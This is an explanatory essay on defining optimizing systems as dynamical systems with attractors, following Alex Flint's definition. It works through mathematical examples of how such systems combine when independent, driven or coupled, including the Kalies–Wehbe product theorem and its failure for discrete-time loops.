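# Composition of Optimizing Systems Defined by Attractors

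## Optimization defined as movement toward an attractor

An optimizing system is one that moves toward a small set of states from a much wider set of starting states, and keeps doing so when something knocks it off course. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl fits this definition. So does a crew of builders with a blueprint and a supply of bricks, because if someone takes down a wall overnight, the crew will rebuild it the next day. In the 1950s, researchers inspired by Norbert Wiener's cybernetics tried to define purposeful behaviour similarly, as reliable convergence on a goal. The idea is now studied mostly in agent foundations, a branch of AI alignment research that looks for exact definitions of terms such as agent, goal and optimization.

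Such systems rarely occur alone. Two thermostats can share a room, and a tree grows in soil full of other organisms. When two optimizing systems are parts of a larger system, the larger system may or may not be an optimizing system itself. If it is, it may move toward the same states as its parts or toward quite different ones. A related question is whether one can tell from a system's motion that it contains two optimizing systems rather than one.

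The answers depend on how optimization is defined. Dovetail, a research group in the field, says in its wiki page *Defining optimization* that there is no accepted formal definition and that people mostly feel they know optimization when they see it. In a 2020 essay on the forum LessWrong, Alex Flint proposed a definition that connects directly to existing mathematics.

### Flint's definition on two examples

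Flint defines an optimizing system in terms of its *configuration space* (or state space), the set of all states the system could be in. This space contains a *target set* and a larger *basin of attraction* around it. The system is an optimizing system if it tends to evolve toward the target set from anywhere in the basin, and continues to tend toward the same set despite *perturbations*, which are outside changes to its state while it is running. Flint applies this definition to whole physical systems, which contain both what does the optimizing and what is optimized, and holds that in general one cannot ask which part is which.

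The essay's opening example is a short program that computes the square root of two by finding the x that minimizes y = (x² − 2)². It starts from a guess of 1, computes the slope there, which is 4x(x² − 2) = −4, and moves x slightly downhill. With a step size of 0.05, the guess goes to 1.2, then to 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, approaching 1.41421. Near the end, each step removes about four fifths of the remaining error.

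Suppose someone uses a debugger to overwrite the guess with 0.5 while the program is running. Most programs would crash or print a wrong answer after a change like this, but this one computes the slope at 0.5 and still reaches √2 after a few extra steps. The configuration space is the set of values the guess can take, the target set contains only √2, and overwriting the guess is the perturbation.

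Flint takes the basin to be every number the computer can represent, which is too large. The curve has a second minimum at −√2, and a guess of −1 ends up there. At exactly 0 the slope is zero, so the guess never moves. Large guesses overshoot. With the step size above, a guess of 3 jumps to −1.2 and then settles at −√2, while a guess of 4 jumps to −7.2, then to about 65, and grows without limit. The interval of guesses around 1 that reach √2 runs from just above 0 to √7, or about 2.65. The definition survives this correction, but the basin has to be worked out from the configuration space, the motion and the target, not chosen separately.

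The ball in a valley is the physical counterpart. Its state consists of a position and a velocity. The basin contains the places in the valley where someone might set the ball down, and the target set contains the bottom, or bottoms if the valley has more than one dip. If someone pushes the ball sideways or uphill, friction and gravity still bring it to rest at a low point. A ball placed beyond the rim rolls somewhere else. If someone carves the ball into a cube, it may stay where it is, and Flint counts this as a perturbation that the system cannot absorb. But the state doesn't include the ball's shape, so in this description the carving changes the law of motion rather than the state.

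Billiard balls on a table also come to rest, but moving one while they are all still bouncing around will probably change the whole arrangement in which they stop. Flint therefore finds that, unlike an optimizing system, the table has no small set of final states to which it returns.

Flint grades optimizing systems on three scales. *Robustness* is how many dimensions one can perturb the system along, and how far along each, without stopping it from tending toward its target set. *Duality* is how far the system divides into an engine that optimizes and an object that the engine acts on. A robot carrying a vase divides cleanly, while a growing tree hardly divides at all. *Retargetability* is how easily a microscopic change can give the system a new target set while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot carry the vase to another spot, but no comparably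 small change makes a ball roll to a different valley floor.

### Attractors

Flint remarks that an optimizing system is very nearly a dynamical system with one or more attractors. A dynamical system is a state space with a rule that gives the state at any later time from the current state. "Attractor" has several definitions, and the one that suits questions about joining systems comes from Conley theory, which studies the large-scale structure of motion. Kalies and Wehbe (2026), in *Compositionality of Global Dynamics in Product and Skew-Product Systems*, define it for compact state spaces, which for ordinary spaces of numbers means bounded and including their own edges.

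The definition has two steps. Take a region U of the state space, and write φ(t, U) for the set of states that the points of U have reached after time t. The region is an *attracting neighbourhood* if there is some time τ > 0 after which the motion has carried all of U, edge included, strictly inside U:

φ(t, cl U) ⊂ int U for all t ≥ τ,

where cl U is the region with its edge and int U is the region without it. An *attractor* is what such a region shrinks to as time goes on. Equivalently, it is the largest set inside U that the motion maps exactly onto itself, losing nothing and adding nothing.

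An example of Kalies and Wehbe shows the definition at work. Let x move on the interval [−1, 1] with velocity

x′ = x − x³.

The velocity is zero at −1, 0 and 1. Between 0 and 1 it is positive, so x drifts right toward 1, and between −1 and 0 it is negative, so x drifts left toward −1. The point 0 is unstable, so a state stays there only if it starts exactly there.

This system is a continuous, rescaled version of Flint's square-root program. If the guess x moves smoothly downhill instead of in discrete steps, it obeys x′ = −4x(x² − 2). Substituting x = √2·u gives u′ = 8(u − u³), which is this system running eight times as fast. The points 1 and −1 correspond to the two square roots of two.

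The system has exactly five attractors:

| Attractor | A region that shrinks to it | Starting states that end up in it |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ (the empty set) | ∅ | none |
| {−1} | [−1, −½] | −1 up to, but not including, 0 |
| {1} | [½, 1] | everything above 0 |
| {−1, 1} | [−1, −½] together with [½, 1] | everything except 0 |
| [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | everything |

There are no other attractors. If an attracting neighbourhood contains 0, then 0 lies in its interior, because the motion carries the whole neighbourhood into its interior and 0 never moves. The neighbourhood therefore contains a small interval around 0, which the motion stretches toward both −1 and 1, so the attractor is all of [−1, 1]. If the neighbourhood does not contain 0, every state in it moves toward −1 or 1, and the attractor consists of one of those points, both or neither. The point 0 is therefore not an attractor, even though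 a state can rest there forever. Neither is the half-interval [0, 1], since any neighbourhood of it includes points to the left of 0, which move toward −1.

The five sets, ordered by containment, form the system's *attractor lattice*. The empty set is at the bottom. {−1} and {1} are both directly above it, and neither contains the other. Next comes {−1, 1}, and [−1, 1] is at the top. The smallest attractor containing any two attractors is their union. The largest attractor inside both is the largest part of their overlap that the motion maps onto itself. The overlap of {−1} and {1} is empty, which is one reason to count the empty set as an attractor.

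Attractors correspond closely but not perfectly to Flint's terms. A reply to Flint's essay objected that it never defines evolving "towards" the target set, which could mean either arriving there or getting nearer by some measure of distance. Attractors remove this ambiguity because they consist of limits. Started at 0.1, the system above passes 0.9 at about time 3 and 0.99 at about time 4.2. It never reaches 1, and the definition does not require it to. Flint's wording would accept [0.9, 1] as a target set, since everything that starts above 0 enters it and stays, but the interval is not an attractor because it is larger than the one it contains. A system thus has many more possible targets than attractors, and the attractor is the smallest of the targets that share a basin.

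### Why smallness does most of the work

Every non-empty compact state space has at least one non-empty attractor. If the region U is the whole space, it has no boundary within itself, so the motion automatically carries it into its own interior. The set it shrinks to is the largest attractor, which contains all the others. In this sense, the full circle of positions is an attractor for a clock hand turning steadily on its dial.

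Having an attractor is therefore not enough to distinguish an optimizing system, so the definition depends on Flint's requirement that the target set be smaller than the basin. In the table, {−1}, {1} and {−1, 1} meet this requirement, and [−1, 1] fails because its basin is no bigger than the set itself. Flint applies the same reasoning to Daniel Filan's well-known test case of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but hardly seems to optimize anything. With an ordinary cap, all the water ends up inside only if it starts there. A molecule placed outside does not return, so the target set and the basin are the same.

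The largest attractor can pass this test. For x′ = −x on [−1, 1], every trajectory converges to 0, so the largest attractor is the single point {0}, and the system is as good an optimizing system as the ball in the valley. Whether a system counts as optimizing therefore depends on how much of the state space flows into how small a part of it, not on the number of attractors or whether any lie below the top of the lattice.

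Dovetail's *Defining optimization* accepts that very simple systems of this kind count as optimizers, and adds that agents are the more interesting class. The broad definition is useful for studying composition because one can combine two one-line equations and see exactly what happens.

### Whether the perturbation clause adds anything

In a review of Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* for LessWrong's *2020 Review*, Vanessa Kosoy argued that the definition's wording about perturbations is redundant. If a disturbance leaves the system inside the basin, the system will by definition still move toward the target. If the disturbance pushes it out of the basin, the definition does not require it to reach the target. On this reading, Flint's definition is equivalent to that of an attractor. Kosoy also objected to Flint's uncertainty over whether the mathematics covers systems that converge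 along some dimensions and not others. It covers them because the target can be a set that fixes some coordinates and leaves the rest free.

Kosoy's argument is correct when the state is disturbed once and then left alone, but it doesn't cover two other cases. In one of them, the disturbance never stops. If the square-root program's guess is reset to 1 after every step, it never gets past 1.2, although both 1 and 1.2 are well inside the basin. This case is not unusual when systems are joined, because each part has a neighbour that keeps acting on it.

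The other case is the ball carved into a cube, where the disturbance changes the law of motion. Knowing the basin under the old law is not enough to determine what happens under the new one. Kalies and Wehbe note that an attracting neighbourhood for one system is also an attracting neighbourhood for every system whose motion is close enough to the original. This guarantee covers only small changes, and the attractor inside the neighbourhood may still move. For example, adding a constant push of 0.1 to x′ = x − x³ on [−2, 2] gives x′ = x − x³ + 0.1. The region from ½ to 2 still traps everything that enters it, but the attractor inside shifts from 1 to about 1.05. With a push of −0.4, the resting point near 1 disappears, and every state between ½ and 2 drifts left out of the region toward the only remaining resting point, at about −1.16.

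Flint could reply that the configuration space should include everything physical, down to the shape of the ball and the program's code in memory. Then every disturbance is a change of state, and Kosoy's point holds without the second exception. But that reply depends heavily on the choice of configuration space.

### Loops as targets

Flint's essay treats a satellite orbiting the Earth in two incompatible ways. Flint first says that the satellite is not an optimizing system, because if nudged it enters a different orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. Later, when comparing optimizing systems with attractors, Flint describes a limit cycle as a system that settles into a stable loop through states of the target set, and gives a satellite in orbit as the example.

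The earlier verdict is right for an idealized satellite, because its orbit is surrounded by other orbits that are just as permanent, and none draws the others in. A true limit cycle does attract nearby paths. The equation already used can provide an example. Suppose a point moves in a disc of radius 2, circling the centre at a steady rate while its distance r from the centre obeys r′ = r − r³. Unless it starts at the exact centre, the point approaches the circle r = 1 and keeps going round forever. That circle is an attractor by the mathematical definition.

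It is unclear whether such a loop is also a target in Flint's sense. The definition's wording allows it, since a set of states can be a target even if the system keeps moving within the set. Read literally, the satellite passage also allows loops, but its example is a system that the essay has already ruled out. None of Flint's other worked examples has a loop as its target. This matters because two systems that each come to rest when left alone can cycle once they influence each other, and someone who accepts only states of rest as targets will then say that the optimization has stopped.

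### How the choice of states changes the size of the target

If the definition depends on the target being small relative to the basin, it needs a way to measure smallness. Another reply to Flint's essay showed that the measurement is easy to rig by adding dummy variables to any system and having the dynamics reset them to zero at every step. The basin then includes every possible setting of the dummies, while the target includes only the setting in which they are all zero. For example, if the square-root program stores its guess in 32 bits, at most 2³² starting values lead to one final value. Adding a thousand idle bits that the program wipes at each step multiplies the number of starting states by 2¹⁰⁰⁰ but leaves the target the same size. By this count the program becomes an enormously stronger optimizer, even though it computes square roots no better than before.

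The reply suggested choosing the configuration space by Occam's razor, preferring the simplest adequate description, but conceded that the result would probably still depend on the observer's prior assumptions. That seems right. A simple ratio of sizes fails in continuous spaces, because the targets {1} and {−1, 1} both have length zero and so cannot be ranked by length.

Widening the frame has a similar effect without any dummy variables. When x′ = x − x³ was restricted to [−1, 1], the attractor [−1, 1] was not a target because it filled its own basin. If x ranges over [−2, 2] under the same law, states outside [−1, 1] drift inward. [−1, 1] is still the largest attractor but fills only half of its basin, so it is now a target, even though the set and the motion near it are unchanged.

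Flint's examples describe states at different levels of detail. For the square-root program, the states are values of one variable. For a computer running gradient descent in general, Flint insists that the states are arrangements of the machine's atoms, so that the analysis always covers a complete system. The boundary between the system and its surroundings can also change. Another response to the essay pointed out that a real satellite experiences drag and slowly falls, so it is an optimizing system with respect to the target "wreckage on the ground", much like the ball in the valley. If the satellite has thrusters that hold its orbit, and the thrusters count as part of the system, then the orbit becomes the target and drag becomes the perturbation.

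Whether a system is an optimizing system sometimes depends on how its states are counted. Flint denies that a universe moving toward thermal equilibrium is an optimizing system, or allows at most that it is an extremely weak one, because nearly all arrangements of its matter are already close to equilibrium, so the target is almost as big as the basin. When the temperature of a metal bar evens out, the uniform states are likewise the overwhelming majority if the bar is described atom by atom, but they are a tiny target within a vast range of possible profiles if it is described by its temperature at each point.

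Describing a system atom by atom creates a further problem for the definition, because the microscopic laws of physics are reversible. Daniel C starts from this fact in the December 2025 essay *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*. Distinct states of a closed system always evolve into distinct states, so a large set of exact states can never evolve into a smaller one. In classical mechanics, the motion preserves volume in the space of positions and momenta, so a region cannot evolve to fit strictly inside itself. If that space is connected and bounded, its only attractors are the empty set and the whole space. Only a subsystem can converge. Whatever confines the subsystem to a few states must move the lost variety elsewhere, as heat into the environment or as records in a memory, unless it already holds information about the subsystem that it can use to cancel the variety.

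Flint anticipated part of the difficulty. Because any sealed chamber eventually runs out of power and decays into a uniform gas, Flint suggests either assuming an external power source or requiring convergence only up to some finite time. The time limit deals with the decay but not with reversibility, which rules out convergence of exact states over any period, however short. An external power source helps more because it opens the system, so differences between starting states can pass into the surroundings, provided that the analyst leaves the surroundings out of the state. A house under construction, for example, has a small target set only because the description tracks the bricks and ignores the heat that the builders give off. This approach is hard to reconcile with Flint's wish to study physically closed and complete systems.

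## What it means to join two optimizing systems

Flint states the definition for physically closed systems, which nothing outside influences except when someone perturbs them. A system that another system keeps influencing is not closed, so joining two closed systems means opening at least one of them. An open system has a target only relative to the input it receives. One therefore cannot say whether the joint system is optimizing without knowing how the parts connect, and even then there are several separate questions to answer.

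### Opening a system

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby distinguished two ways of joining machines. One can force them together, like cars locked in a crash, but then neither is the same machine as before. To keep both intact, each machine may act on the other only through the other's inputs, which are the conditions its behaviour depends on. A machine without inputs can therefore be joined this way only as the one that drives the other.

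Spivak (2016), in *The steady states of coupled dynamical systems compose according to matrix arithmetic*, gives a definition of an *open system* that fits this idea. It consists of a set of states S and two functions. The update function takes the current input and the current state and returns the next state. The readout function turns the state into an output, which other systems can receive as their input:

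update: A × S → S,  readout: S → B,

where A is the set of possible inputs and B the set of possible outputs. In continuous time, a velocity that depends on both input and state replaces the update function.

Take a heated room with its thermostat dial at 20 °C. The state is the room temperature T, and the input is the outside temperature E. In each step the room closes a tenth of the gap between inside and outside, and the heater adds 0.4 degrees for every degree by which the room falls short of 20:

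next T = T + 0.1(E − T) + 0.4(20 − T).

Above 20 degrees the heater is off and the last term is zero. The readout is T itself, which would affect a neighbouring room through the wall.

If it is 10 degrees outside and the room also starts at 10, its temperature rises to 14, 16, 17 and then 17.5, approaching 18. If it is 0 degrees outside, the room approaches 16. When the outside temperature E is below 20 degrees, the room approaches 16 + 0.2E, and on warmer days it approaches E. The room recovers from an open window or a burst of sunshine, as an optimizing system should, but the temperature it returns to depends on the temperature outside.

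Spivak calls a state steady for a given input if the update leaves it unchanged. This is a weaker condition than being a target, since a ball balanced on a hilltop is also steady. Angeli and Sontag use a stronger condition in *Monotone Control Systems*, where they consider open systems in which every constant input has exactly one resting state, and that state is stable and attracts every starting state. The system's *static input/state characteristic* is the function that assigns to each constant input its resting state. For the room, this function is the rule just given.

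Angeli and Sontag also show what happens when the input to a monotone system varies. For the room, monotone means that warmer weather or a warmer start never leaves it colder later. Under mild conditions, if the input settles, the state settles at the resting state for the input's final value. If the input keeps varying, the output of a system with a single input and output eventually stays between the resting outputs for the lowest and highest inputs. Their theorems are for continuous time, but the room behaves the same way. If the outside temperature alternates between 0 and 10 at every step, the room never settles at one temperature but ends up alternating between about 16.7 and 17.3, within the range from 16 to 18.

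One could keep Flint's closed systems by counting the weather as part of the state. If the outside temperature E is a second coordinate that never changes by itself, there is one resting state for each value of E, and these states form a line in the space of pairs (E, T). No single point on the line is an attractor, because nothing restores E after someone changes it. The smallest non-empty attractor is the whole line, so the line is the room's target, whereas the same room has a single point as its target when the weather is a fixed input.

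### Ways of connecting the parts

The other way to close an open system is to connect its input to another system's readout. The state of the joint system is then a pair (x, y) that lists the states of both parts. In continuous time, there are three cases:

| Kind of joining | Motion of x | Motion of y |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | x′ = f(x) | y′ = g(y) |
| Driven (y drives x) | x′ = f(x, y) | y′ = g(y) |
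| Coupled | x′ = f(x, y) | y′ = g(x, y) |

Kalies and Wehbe call an independent pair a product system and a driven pair a skew-product system. Ashby's examples of driving are a microphone connected to an amplifier and a motor nerve that grows down to a muscle in an embryo. Both parts satisfy Flint's definition as it stands only in an independent pair, because both are closed.

To test whether one variable affects another, Ashby proposes changing the first, keeping everything else fixed, and checking whether the second variable's next value changes. The result may depend on the state in which the test is done. For example, if the next value of y is 2uy − z, then u affects y except where y is zero. Two parts can therefore interact in one region of the state space but not in another.

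Knowing the parts and the direction of influence is still not enough to predict how the joined system will behave. Ashby gives an example in which the same two machines, a driver with three states and a driven machine with four, are wired together in two ways. The wirings differ in the input that the driven machine receives for each state of the driver. Under one wiring, the pair returns to its starting state after two steps and repeats that loop forever. Under the other, the pair starts in the same state but enters a different loop after five steps and never returns to where it started.

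*An Algebra of Resource Sharing Machines* (Libkind, 2020) contrasts feeding outputs into inputs with another way of joining systems, in which both act on one shared variable and their effects add. People talking are joined in this second way because they all act on the same air and react to it, whereas people passing notes feed outputs into inputs.

Libkind's main example is a population of rabbits and foxes. One system describes growth, with rabbits breeding at rate r′ = βr and foxes multiplying as they eat them, f′ = αrf. Another describes decline, with f′ = −δf and r′ = −γfr. Both describe the same animals, so the joint system has two coordinates and not four, and the velocities add up to

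r′ = βr − γfr,  f′ = αrf − δf,

the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. In the decline system alone, the foxes die out from every starting state. In the joint system, if both species are present and not exactly in balance, their numbers cycle forever. Each cycle lies among others that are just as permanent, like the orbits of an idealized satellite, so there is no small set of populations toward which the rest move.

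When systems move in discrete steps, sharing can even leave the joint system unable to move. Libkind joins a counter that cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3 to one that cycles through 0, 1 and 2, and requires their numbers to be both odd or both even. When both are at 2, the longer counter must go to 3 and the shorter one to 0. Since 3 is odd and 0 is even, the joint system has no next state.

### Four questions about the whole

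Once the connection is fixed, one can ask at least four things about the joint system:

- Does it have a small attractor at all?
- Does each part still end in its own target?
- How much of the joint state space lies in the basin?
- Which perturbations can the whole absorb?

A driven pair is enough to show that the answers can differ. Let the driven part be the system from the previous section with targets at 1 and −1, now with an input y:

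x′ = x − x³ + y,  y′ = −0.4 − y,

where x ranges over [−2, 2] and y over [−1, 1]. The driver settles at −0.4 from anywhere. Since a constant push of that size leaves x only its resting point near −1.16, every state of the joint system ends up at the single point (−1.16, −0.4).

The pair's attractor is therefore a single point, and its basin is the entire joint state space. Neither of x's two original targets had a basin of more than half the interval. By these measures, the joint system is a better optimizing system than x was alone. But it no longer serves someone who wanted x to reach 1, because that target is gone, and the target at −1 has moved. The driver still reaches its own target. The pair recovers from any single change to x or y that stays within their ranges, but not from a jammed driver. For example, if y sticks at +0.4, x goes to +1.16.

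The answers also depend on how long we observe the system. With the driver already at −0.4, x takes about 17 units of time to fall from 1 to 0, because it moves very slowly around 0.58. At time 10 it is still near 0.55. If we follow Flint's suggestion and require convergence only up to a finite time, the verdict on this pair could therefore depend on the time limit.

Asking whether a part ends in "its own target" is ambiguous for open systems, because the target can depend on the input. For the input −0.4, x should end at exactly −1.16. If the target is the one for the input a part actually receives, the question is almost trivial when the joint system is at rest, because each part is then steady for the input it receives from the other. Spivak's rule for combining steady states relies on this fact. The answer is informative only if the part's target is chosen before the parts are joined.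 It can be the target the part has at some reference input, such as y = 0, or the one its designer wanted, such as the dial setting when two thermostats share a room.

A combined system can also be more robust than its parts to some perturbations and less robust to others. Flint's essay adds a robot to the ball in the valley, with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. The target is unchanged, but the pair can withstand disturbances that would stop the ball alone. For example, if someone builds a barrier across the slope, the robot can lift the ball over it. But the robot also makes the system easy to retarget, since flipping a few bits in its memory could make it carry the ball to the top.

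### Solving a task by joining an environment

In the discussion of Flint's essay, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah defined solving a task in terms of joining an object to an environment. A task is an environment together with a target set. An object O solves the task if adding O to the environment makes the combined system an optimizing system for that target set. O performs better if the combined system reaches the target set faster and withstands more disturbances. O's intelligence is more general if it can solve more tasks and more varied ones.

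This makes composition basic to the definition. Flint declines to single out an optimizer within a system, but Shah's proposal lets us assess a component by comparing the environment with and without it. On a 10-degree day, an unheated room approaches 10 degrees, and the same room with the thermostat and heater from above approaches 18. The thermostat and heater therefore solve the task of bringing this room to between 17 and 19 degrees. They solve no task on a shelf, and we couldn't determine which tasks they can solve by inspecting them there without also considering a room.

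However, the word "adding" doesn't specify how the two systems are connected. Suppose an installer mounts the thermostat's sensor on the outside of the wall. On the same 10-degree day, the sensor always reads 10, so the heater adds 4 degrees at every step and the room's temperature approaches 50. The device and the room are the same as before, so strictly speaking, an object solves a task only relative to a particular way of connecting it.

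Shah also pointed out that the definition gives some objects too much credit. An accounting program and its human user together form an optimizing system for correct accounts, although the human does much of the steering. Shah tentatively suggested requiring the whole system to withstand perturbations in the human's behaviour. This gives a way to assign credit, because if the accounts still come out right when the user behaves erratically, the program must be doing more of the steering.

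Taken literally, the definition also understates what some objects contribute. Flint's robot does not turn the valley into an optimizing system, because the ball was already going to roll to the bottom. The robot only makes the ball's arrival more reliable. A better fit for this case is the notion Flint suggested in reply to Shah, that an AI is inner-aligned if adding it to a system that contains a person pursuing some goal leaves the target set unchanged but alters how fast or how robustly the system converges on it.

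Flint also asked where the goal is stored. A robot that can put a vase in many places stores different coordinates for each place, so strictly speaking it is a different object for each task. Flint proposed treating the robot as a function from goals to objects, whereas Shah had imagined that the task would come with its own specification. In the language of open systems, Shah's version makes the goal an input, so one object can solve all the tasks.

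Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) develop a related idea formally in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They connect an agent and an environment, both open, into one closed system and choose a "good set" of joint states. The agent is a *good regulator* if the good set contains a non-empty collection of states that the system never leaves once inside. One of their examples of a good set is a room between 19 and 25 degrees. With its dial at 20, the thermostat above passes this test if the outside temperature is constant and between 15 and 25 degrees. It fails on a 10-degree day, when the room ends up at 18 degrees whatever its starting temperature.

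This test requires much less than Shah's. The system only has to stay in the good set from some starting state, not return to it from elsewhere, so a bottle cap would pass. The test also treats the agent and the environment almost alike, since the good set may restrict the states of either or both. Virgo and colleagues accept that calling the agent the regulator is therefore a stance the observer takes, and that another observer might attribute different goals to the same system.

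## Joining systems that do not interact

Joining two closed systems that do not influence each other changes only how we describe them, with their states x and y written as one joint state (x, y). If the first system has an attractor A and the second has an attractor B, then the joint system has an attractor A × B, the set of all joint states with x in A and y in B.

The proof uses the definition of an attractor, which gives a region U around A that the motion eventually carries strictly inside itself, and a similar region V around B. Each coordinate moves as it would alone, so after the longer of the two times this takes, the motion has carried U × V strictly inside itself, and U × V shrinks to A × B. A joint state ends up in A × B if x starts in the basin of A and y starts in the basin of B, so the pair recovers from a disturbance if both parts are still in their basins afterward.

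To count as an optimizing system, the pair also needs a target smaller than its basin, and it has one if either part does. For example, a room with a thermostat can be paired with a steadily turning clock hand in another building, which optimizes nothing. The joint target fixes the temperature and leaves the hand free, so it is still much smaller than the joint basin. Any number of parts like the clock hand can be added to an optimizing system, and the whole will still be an optimizing system.

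### Targets that are not pairs

It is harder to say whether the joint system has any attractors besides these pairs. William Kalies posed this question to his advisee Tony Wehbe, who worked on it at the Topos Institute. *Composition of attractor lattices* (Wehbe, 2026) shows that a list of pairs can contain extra entries and also omit some attractors.

The list of all pairs of attractors, one from each system, is longer than the list of joint attractors because every pair that includes the empty set describes the same thing, an empty set of joint states. For example, x′ = x − x³ has five attractors and y′ = −y has two, ∅ and {0}, which makes ten pairs. Six of these pairs include the empty set and count as a single attractor, so the joint system has only five.

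To see how the list can be too short, take two copies of a simple growth law on the unit square:

x′ = x(1 − x),  y′ = y(1 − y),

where x and y both lie between 0 and 1. Each coordinate rises to 1 unless it starts at exactly 0, so each part has three attractors: ∅, {1} and [0, 1]. The joint system has six:

| Joint attractor | What it requires | Starting states that end up in it |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | impossible to satisfy | none |
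| the corner (1, 1) | both parts have reached their targets | x > 0 and y > 0 |
| the right edge, x = 1 | x has reached its target | x > 0 |
| the top edge, y = 1 | y has reached its target | y > 0 |
| the right and top edges together | at least one part has reached its target | everything except (0, 0) |
| the whole square | nothing | everything |

The fifth of these, shaped like an L turned upside down and backwards, is not a pair. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and any set of the form A × B that contains both must also contain (0, 0), which the L does not. It is still an attractor. In the region where x or y is at least ½, whichever coordinate has reached ½ keeps rising, so the motion carries the region into its own interior. The region shrinks to the L because any state with both coordinates below 1, traced back in time, comes from near (0, 0), outside the region.

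This corner-shaped attractor comes from joining the two systems' targets with "or". The condition "at least one system has reached its target" applies to the joint state and has no counterpart in the description of either system alone. Wehbe attributes the attractor to the interaction of the two systems, which is misleading because neither affects the other.

### The product theorem

Kalies and Wehbe prove that, for continuous-time systems, every attractor of an independent pair is a finite union of sets of the form A × B, where A is an attractor of the first system and B is an attractor of the second. The condition "x is in A" defines a joint attractor if y can be anywhere in its own largest attractor, and "y is in B" does the same if x can be anywhere in its largest attractor. Combining such conditions with "and" and "or" yields every attractor of the joint system.

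The resulting lattice is called the *coproduct* of the parts' lattices, which also implies that the combination creates no new relations between the parts' attractors beyond giving them a common top and a common bottom. If "x is in A and y is in B" guarantees "x is in A′ or y is in B′", then A must lie inside A′ or B must lie inside B′. Otherwise, one could choose an x in A but outside A′ and a y in B but outside B′. Because the parts are independent, (x, y) would be a legitimate joint state, and it would satisfy the first condition but violate the second.

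The number of joint attractors can grow quickly. Two copies of x′ = x − x³ have five attractors each, but together they have 48. The joint states form a square whose corners, at (±1, ±1), are the stable resting points. Any set of corners, including the empty set, is an attractor, which gives 16. An attractor can also contain whole edges of the square if it contains the corners at both ends of each, which gives 31 more. The whole square, including its interior, is the 48th.

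One of the 16 consists of the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the two parts are in the same state. Half the square flows into this set, so agreement between x and y is a target of the joint system, although neither part responds to the other. If someone pushes x from 1 to −1, the agreement ends and nothing restores it. An observer who saw only that the parts usually agreed after starting on the same side of zero could easily mistake this for coordination.

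Kalies and Wehbe also study driven pairs, but they recover the joint attractors from the parts' attractors only under further conditions, such as a slow driver.

### Loops that stay in step

The theorem fails for systems that move in discrete steps. The counterexample of Kalies and Wehbe uses the rule

next x = −tanh(2x),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The minus sign makes x change sign at every step. From a start of 0.1, x goes to −0.20, 0.38, −0.64, 0.85 and −0.94, and settles into alternating between p and −p, where p is about 0.96. On the interval from −p to p, this part has three attractors: ∅, the two-step loop {p, −p} and the whole interval.

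Suppose two copies run side by side, with states x and y. If x and y start with the same sign, they change sign together at every step, so they end up in the loop that alternates between (p, p) and (−p, −p). If they start with opposite signs, they end up alternating between (p, −p) and (−p, p). Each loop attracts half the square, apart from the lines where x or y is zero, so the in-step loop and the out-of-step loop are both attractors.

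The parts' lattices cannot generate either loop. They contain the condition "x is in its loop" but no condition that distinguishes p from −p, because neither point is an attractor by itself. Combining the available conditions with "and" and "or" gives six joint attractors, as on the unit square, but the joint system has eight. With the two copies of x′ = x − x³, by contrast, "both at 1, or both at −1" could be formed because 1 and −1 were separate attractors of each part.

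If one part repeats every a steps and the other every b steps, the joint system has gcd(a, b) separate loops, each lcm(a, b) steps long, where gcd is the greatest common divisor and lcm the least common multiple. Bridoux, Crespelle and colleagues (2025) use this rule in *Dividing sum of cycles in the semiring of functional digraphs*, their study of finite systems that move in steps. Two two-step loops give two joint loops of two steps, and a four-step and a six-step loop give two joint loops of twelve steps. A two-step and a three-step loop give only one, of six steps, because the parts pass through every combination of their states before repeating. A pair of loops therefore gives more than one joint attractor only if their lengths have a common factor greater than 1.

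Such loops also occur in ordinary optimization programs. With a step size of 0.15 instead of 0.05, Flint's square-root program overshoots too much to settle. A guess that starts at 1 ends up alternating between about 1.03 and 1.61. Two copies of the program on unconnected computers then have two joint attractors, one in step and one out of step, and their initial guesses determine which one they reach.

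### Why continuous time rules this out

In continuous time, a state moving round a loop passes through every point on it instead of jumping between separate points. For example, two copies of the point that settles into circling the centre of a disc at distance 1 can circle with the second a quarter-turn behind the first. Left alone, they keep this lag, and the joint state goes round a loop. But a small nudge to the second point along its circle changes the lag slightly, and nothing restores it. The loop for each lag is surrounded by the loops for other lags, so none of them is an attractor. The only attractor is the set of all combinations of positions on the two circles, which is the pair of the parts' attractors. With the tanh rule, by contrast, only two lags are possible, and no small nudge leads from one to the other.

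The proof by Kalies and Wehbe makes this general. It relies on *recurrent components*, the pieces of a state space where motion can keep returning if one allows arbitrarily small nudges along the way. A resting point is one, even if it is unstable, and so is a loop. Three facts combine:

- A joint state is recurrent exactly when both of its coordinates are, in discrete and continuous time alike.
- In continuous time, the recurrent components are the connected pieces of the recurrent set. In discrete time a component may consist of separate points, as {p, −p} does.
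- If two pieces are connected, the set of all pairs drawn from them is connected too.

In continuous time, each recurrent component of the joint system is therefore a pair of components, one from each part. The components and the order in which motion can pass between them determine the attractor lattice, and pairing the components corresponds exactly to taking the coproduct of the lattices. For the tanh rule, the argument fails at the second fact, because the four pairs drawn from {p, −p} and {p, −p} are separate points that split into two loops.

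Recording a continuous system at regular intervals does not by itself cause the failure. The tanh rule could not come from recording a point that moves continuously along a line by a fixed law. The rule sends 0.1 to −0.20 and 0.2 to −0.38, which reverses their order. Two points following such a law would have to meet before they could change places, and after meeting they would move together. The exception matters mainly for systems that actually move in steps, such as computer programs.

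### How sizes combine

The theorem describes which targets the joint system has but not how likely it is to reach them. Consider the law

x′ = x(1 − x)(x − 0.1)

on the interval from 0 to 1. Every state above 0.1 moves to 1 and every state below it moves to 0, so the basin of 1 covers 90 percent of the interval. With two independent copies, both reach 1 from 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of the joint state space. With ten copies, all of them reach 1 from only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Basin fractions multiply, so a joint target that requires every part to succeed becomes fragile as the number of parts grows, even when each part is reliable.

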